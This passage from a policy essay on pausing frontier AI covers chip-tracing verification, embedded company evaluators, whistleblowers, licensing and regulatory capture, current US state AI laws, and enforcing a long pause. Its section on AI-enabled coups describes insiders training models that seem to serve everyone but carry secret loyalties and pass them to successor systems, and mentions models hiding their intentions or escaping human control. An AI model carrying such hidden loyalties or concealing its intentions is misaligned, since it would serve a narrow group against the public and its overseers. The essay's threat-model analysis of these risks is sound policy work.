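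The model also assumes that being overtaken is a decisive loss, even though the leader in Gan's main scenario restarts on schedule and still finishes first. Without an agreement, the follower would advance anyway. Secret cheating makes the world less safe than an open race mainly if a less careful country gains a dangerous lead while the more careful one waits.

### Counting chips

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, which is longer than any agreement lasts in Gan's example. The United States and China have the same capability ceiling under the plan, so the closest match is Gan's case of two equally advanced countries. In that case, if a secret programme would need 12 months to gain a decisive lead at the start of the pause, the agreement lasts 12.4 months. Plan A lets compute double only once a year, half as often as Gan assumes. By Gan's equations, this slower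 growth would extend the agreement to about 22 months, still far short of five years.

Plan A therefore relies on making a large secret programme nearly impossible. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them all to licensed data centres that both sides could inspect. Equipment in those centres would show each country what the other's chips were doing. This technology would take a year or two to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first round of hardware would cost several billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

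Chips suit this kind of accounting. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure computing power and that only a few companies have enough of it for frontier training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres never train AI and the chip supply chain has very few producers. Inspectors also have to check how each site uses its chips.

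The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a well-run Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States clear evidence. The team's members disagreed about this range. Their median was equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, before accounting for possible discovery.

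A hidden stock of 1.5 million H100s would be a small share of the total number of chips, but at the speed MIRI's figures imply, those chips could together repeat the training of Grok 4 in about four days. They would be an immediate danger if the best models at the time of the deal were already close to dangerous, which is one reason the team would like an agreement to start early.

Still, a country that hides a small fraction of its chips would gain far less time than Gan's example suggests, because the follower in that example cheats with its whole research programme. In Gan's model, research speed falls with the square root of compute. In the simpler version of the catch-up equation, where compute doesn't grow, a secret programme would take about 20 months to catch up with a tenth of the follower's chips and about 28 with a hundredth, instead of 12 with all of them.

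According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to cause an intelligence explosion. This estimate holds only if the hidden project can't get much better algorithms. In the discussion of the group's *AI 2040*, one reader pointed out that if two governments both knew of an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence, each could run it without the other knowing. Counting chips would then offer little protection.

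Governments have a mixed record of tracking chips under export controls. IFP's *The H20 Problem* found that Tencent had installed Nvidia chips in a facility used to train a large model, very probably in breach of American rules. It also found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than three million advanced chip dies for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of those rules. Outsiders did learn of these cases, but only after the chips had been made or installed. Under Plan A, China would help enforce the controls, which should make tracing easier.

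Proving that no hidden site exists is harder than checking a known one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses this problem and the conflict between openness and security. An inspector who can see enough to confirm compliance may also see military or commercial secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing such secrets. The AI Futures Project thinks that if countries reached a deal before the tools were ready, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while.

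### Evaluators inside companies

Inside a single company, people can do much of the checking. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The evaluators could observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and talk directly to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work and would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

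OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but said the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

Evaluators with full access would probably notice a large undeclared training run, because it would use thousands of chips and involve many of their colleagues. They would still find it hard to tell safety work from capability work. The public's knowledge also depends on what the company lets evaluators publish, as the cuts to METR's October assessment of Anthropic showed.

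In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff.

Gyges wrote this a month before METR's team started at Anthropic, but the objection about authority still applies. A company that wanted to hide something could end a voluntary arrangement, although ending it suddenly would be a warning sign. A law could remove that option, and Amodei has since included embedded evaluators in his proposals for legislation. Anthropic admits there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

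The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for rules within the United States. But evaluators at American companies cannot see into classified or Chinese laboratories, and an international agreement would need checks that could withstand a hostile government.

### Protecting whistleblowers

A secret project needs staff, any of whom might reveal it. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing employees and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to check how a company divides its compute, if penalties for cheating were harsh. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, whistleblowers would also help find hidden chips.

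How likely staff are to expose a secret project depends on the country. If one employee in a thousand would report a secret project in any given year, a project with 1,000 staff has a 63% chance of exposure within a year. In the Soviet Union the rate was far lower. If the biological weapons programme employed 20,000 people on average, its staff worked about 300,000 person-years between the founding of Biopreparat and Pasechnik's defection. At one revelation per 300,000 person-years, a project with 1,000 staff would stay secret for an average of 300 years.

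Legal protection can make people more likely to report secret projects in countries whose courts will enforce it against the government, but it does little for someone whose government is running the project. An agreement could help such people by committing the other members to grant asylum to anyone who reveals a hidden programme. Pasechnik, for example, told what he knew only after leaving the Soviet Union.

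## Licensing, dominant companies and the concentration of power

Licensing makes secret development harder, because developers have to tell a regulator what they plan to train or release. But it also gives the regulator power over who may build frontier AI, and companies that already have licences benefit if newcomers struggle to get them. Critics fear that a slowdown enforced through licences would leave too much power with a few companies, or with the government that licenses them.

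### How licensing can favour large companies

Many compliance costs are about the same for every company, so they weigh more on small ones. If each developer had to spend $25 million a year on tests and paperwork, roughly what Alexander assumed for safety testing, that would take a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's.

| Company | Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
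|---|---|---|
| Startup | $50 million | 50% |
| Medium-sized developer | $500 million | 5% |
| Company of Anthropic's size | $68 billion | 0.04% |

Waiting for approval can cost a startup more than the tests do. A startup that spends $20 million a month and has no other product to sell would lose $120 million during a six-month wait, while a large company could keep selling its existing models.

These costs matter less at the frontier, where a training run can cost billions of dollars and few startups could compete anyway. A bigger concern there is that the regulator might refuse approval. If investors see a one-in-five chance that it will reject a model that costs $5 billion to train, their expected loss is $1 billion, 40 times the compliance cost in the example. An established company with a good record and contacts in government would probably face a lower risk of refusal.

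Medical devices offer some evidence on regulatory delay. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to seek American approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited about seven months longer than the companies that followed it. Small companies were less likely to go first. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, but approval came much faster once the regulator published objective guidelines. An AI regulator could therefore reduce the disadvantage to newcomers by publishing its criteria early.

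Writing those criteria is difficult without help from the leading companies, which know the most about frontier models and have already drafted detailed proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined one from OpenAI and found that it was most specific about preemption (having federal law override state laws). It was much vaguer about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who would assess the models, so policymakers would have to work out most of that themselves.

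A pause can also protect leading companies without licensing. Suppose governments cap training at 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but let companies keep selling the models they already have. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training GPT-5 took 66 times that much compute. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, a newcomer would have to wait about four years before it could legally train an equally good model.

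A limit on only the most capable models would narrow the leading companies' advantage, because followers could keep improving until they reached the limit. In a post archived by The Code, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would prefer this kind of pacing, and that such pacing would hurt the leading companies and help their challengers, including open-weight developers.

### Regulatory capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because it protects them from competition. A rule that keeps out rivals may be worth millions of dollars to each of a few companies while costing each customer only a little, so the companies lobby much harder than customers do. The result is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

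One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines that flew between American states. It had not let a new major airline into the market since 1938. Between 1950 and 1974, 79 companies applied to start scheduled domestic services, and the board approved none.

The board had no control over flights within one state, which allows a rough comparison with the fares it regulated. In the mid-1970s, a flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles cost about $19, while a flight of the same length from Chicago to Minneapolis cost about $39. Heavier traffic and better weather in California may explain part of the difference.

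Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over airline routes and fares. It kept safety certification under a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, and flying continued to get safer. The airline case is therefore strong evidence against letting a regulator decide whether a market needs another company, but much weaker evidence against requiring companies to pass safety tests, as most proposals for licensing AI would.

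Safety regulators can become too close to the companies they oversee. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, an airliner whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Such regulatory capture would be especially harmful for AI, because licensing could keep out competitors without making the approved models safe.

Some critics accuse Anthropic of seeking this sort of advantage. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* objects to Amodei's proposal to let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. It compares regulatory capture to the makers of new drugs designing an approval process so expensive that nobody could sell generic copies.

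### What current rules require

The main American rules for frontier AI require disclosure and, in some cases, audits. None requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model.

| Rule | What developers must do | Approval needed for a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report serious incidents | No |
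| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, and register with the state | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same as New York, except that safety plans are not due until 2028, when annual independent audits also begin | No |
| White House accord, signed in September 2026 | Set up internal controls, internal and outside audits, and oversight by the board | No, and the whole accord is voluntary |

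The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws are similar enough to have in effect created a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer must publish its report on a new model by the day of release, but it can release the model before anyone has read the report.

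New York and Illinois come closest to licensing in their registration rules. A large developer may not build or operate a frontier model there until it has filed a statement naming its owners and contacts and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement does not cover the model's safety. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the penalty in Illinois for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A company with billions in revenue would barely notice a penalty of that size.

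These laws are unlikely to entrench the leading companies, because they require little of other companies. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, and GPT-5 may not be one of them, according to Epoch AI's estimate. Analysts expect about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The revenue threshold will matter more as the number of these models grows.

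Exempting small companies can leave dangerous models unregulated. In the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too. A revenue threshold also exempts a company that has billions from investors but few customers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also cover companies that spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

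Unlike the state disclosure laws, Anthropic's proposal would let the government block the deployment of dangerous models, which makes it much closer to licensing. Its compute threshold would be 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the states' figure. The Sanders–Casar bill would go further by requiring developers to get approval before every deployment it covers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence creates no legal duties. Its six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). President Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. In December, they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model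 safety’* (Stan, 2026).

The accord allows for the possibility that its measures will later become law. If they do, newcomers could face standards that six of their largest competitors wrote. Legislators could reduce that danger by letting smaller developers and independent researchers help revise the standards first.

### Whether companies should pace themselves

Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar, accepts that Amodei is sincere about the risks of AI but objects to letting him shape the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls Amodei's plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". The company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. It had already adopted many of the testing practices that he wanted the government to require of everyone.

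Karpf doubts that evaluators working inside the companies would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. AI companies also pay far more than most evaluators earn, so evaluators would have a reason to please a possible future employer. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. He would rather see government agencies enforce the law and hold AI companies liable for harm.

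Illinois's law partly answers this objection. Audits will be compulsory, developers and auditors may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses its auditor, who may want to keep a valuable client. A draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee the auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026). That would give auditors more reason to be strict, although a shortage of licensed auditors could delay smaller developers.

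Amodei denies seeking rules that protect Anthropic. He said the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and pointed to exemptions for companies below a certain revenue or level of spending (Fortune, 2026). He also argues that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation. Training costs support that point, since most companies could not afford to train frontier models even without any rules.

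Lawfare notes that startups dispute that the exemptions protect them. One possible reason is that large customers may demand the same safety documents from every supplier, whatever the law requires. A survey of what exempt companies spend on compliance would show how serious this problem is. The exemptions also don't help a medium-sized company that has just passed the threshold, such as the one in the example that would spend 5% of its revenue on compliance.

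Competition law limits what the leading companies can do together. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that competition law might also block the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic has suggested. Companies can still lobby together for a law that slows them all, and obeying it would generally not count as a conspiracy. But such a law would also remove some of the protection of competition law, so legislators would have to make sure companies could not use the limits to divide up the market.

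### AI-enabled coups

Ordinary monopolies raise prices and slow innovation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that control of very capable AI could also let a few people take over a country.

Anyone who wants to take over a government today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in 1991, for example, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader who controlled those systems would need far fewer people to cooperate.

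A head of state could openly replace human staff with AI that obeys only the head of state. An insider at an AI company could train models that appear to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to the insider. Those models might pass on that loyalty when they help build their successors, including systems the armed forces later buy. A small group with sole access to an AI could also use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into military computers.

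By leaving fewer companies with comparable models, licensing could increase the risk that an AI company's leaders stage a successful coup. If four companies have similar AI and the leaders of one attempt a coup, the other three can help the government defend itself. If one company is far ahead, its leaders may be impossible to stop.

Slower progress can also reduce the concentration of power. When AI improves very quickly, a company six months ahead may have vastly stronger models than its rivals, but when progress is slow, the same lead gives it a much smaller advantage. The AI Futures Project's older-models rule would also help, because the public would normally get new models first. A slowdown therefore reduces the danger of a coup if it narrows the gap between developers, but increases that danger if it removes competitors or lets a favoured group continue development.

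Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several groups that can check one another. A licensing system could make such measures a condition of approval. The state laws do not require these measures, because they define catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, autonomous crimes such as cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government.

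The size of the risk is very uncertain, since nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. The risk does not depend on AI being misaligned, because a model that perfectly obeyed the wrong person would be enough. Better alignment research alone would therefore not remove it.

### When fewer developers could be safer

Having fewer developers can also reduce risk. In the race models described earlier, removing a close rival often lets the leader take more precautions. A regulator would find it easier to inspect a few companies than dozens. METR's team inside Anthropic has six people, so similar teams would require 30 people at five companies and 300 at 50 companies, and the world may not have 300 qualified people. There would also be fewer sets of model weights to protect from theft.

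Most of these benefits do not require a monopoly. Going from ten frontier companies to three removes most of the inspection work and leaves competitors that can check one another. A further reduction to one would remove that check and save much less work. A monopoly would end the race within one country, but the regulator would have nobody else to ask for a second opinion on what is safe. If the economy depended on that one company, the government might not dare to shut down its models.

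### Power gained by the state

A government that can refuse permission can use that power against companies it dislikes. The AI Futures Project warns that its own preferred option, a ceiling on risk, is more open to such abuse than a limit on compute. A limit on compute applies equally to every frontier company, and auditors can measure whether a company has broken it. Enforcing a ceiling on risk requires risk estimates, which depend on an assessor's judgement, and a company given an unfairly high estimate would struggle to prove the assessor was biased.

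A government might also take a bribe to ignore a friendly company's violation of a compute limit, but the AI Futures Project thinks investigators would be more likely to catch this than a biased estimate of risk.

American broadcasting shows how such pressure can work. In September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating the Watergate break-in, President Nixon told aides that the newspaper's owner would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included some of Nixon's supporters challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both, but spent more than $1 million on lawyers, and its share price fell by more than half. An AI company might give in to political demands just to avoid a long fight over approval.

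The AI Futures Project proposes averaging the estimates of several outside assessors and keeping each assessor's weight the same for every company. That would make it harder for an official to punish one company by changing the weights, though a government could still choose assessors who shared its views. Published reasons and a right to a quick court appeal would make abuse easier to challenge.

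The US government already reviews frontier models under a voluntary framework that it has kept confidential. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, urged President Trump to publish the framework. While it remains secret, outsiders cannot check whether the government treats all companies alike.

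### Enforcing an indefinite pause

The power a government needs to enforce a pause depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. In the 2023 debate, the researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He thought such a delay would probably do net harm, partly because of what governments would have to do to enforce it.

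He thinks a temporary pause could easily become indefinite. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some nuclear power plants for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent exit from nuclear power. An AI pause might also become permanent if developers had to prove that a model was safe before resuming, because nobody knows how to prove that a model is not hiding its intentions.

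Under a worldwide ban, every country would have a growing reason to break it. Barnett compared the problem to tax havens, which survive because a country can attract money by refusing to join everyone else, and he expected the rewards from advanced AI to be much larger. Training would also get cheaper. If the ban made chips ten times as expensive, but the cost of computing kept halving every two to three years, the price would return to its old level in seven to ten years. Better algorithms would shorten that time.

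Eventually, people might be able to train dangerous models on ordinary computers. Barnett concluded that keeping up a pause for more than a few decades would probably require something like a global police state. He feared that such a state would damage political culture long after the pause ended. He still thought a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough.

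In the same debate, David Manheim defended a more limited moratorium in *What's in a Pause?* (2023). He wanted countries to build an international system that would oversee large training runs and hold back dangerous models until developers could show that the models were safe. It would focus on a few large developers and would not have to monitor everyone's computer. It could also approve safer models one at a time, so ending the moratorium would not require a single decision to allow everything.

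Manheim's reply is convincing for a pause of several years, because frontier training still needs thousands of chips, which few companies have. It is weaker for a pause of several decades, because home computers might by then be powerful enough for such training. Research limits like those in MIRI's draft treaty could delay this. They are less intrusive than watching every home but would still restrict what scientists may study and publish.

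A government could limit these powers by making them expire unless legislators renewed them every year or two. This would make an indefinite pause harder to impose by accident, but it would also make a pause more likely to end suddenly because of a failed vote. The law would therefore need to set out in advance how the restrictions would loosen if legislators did not renew it.
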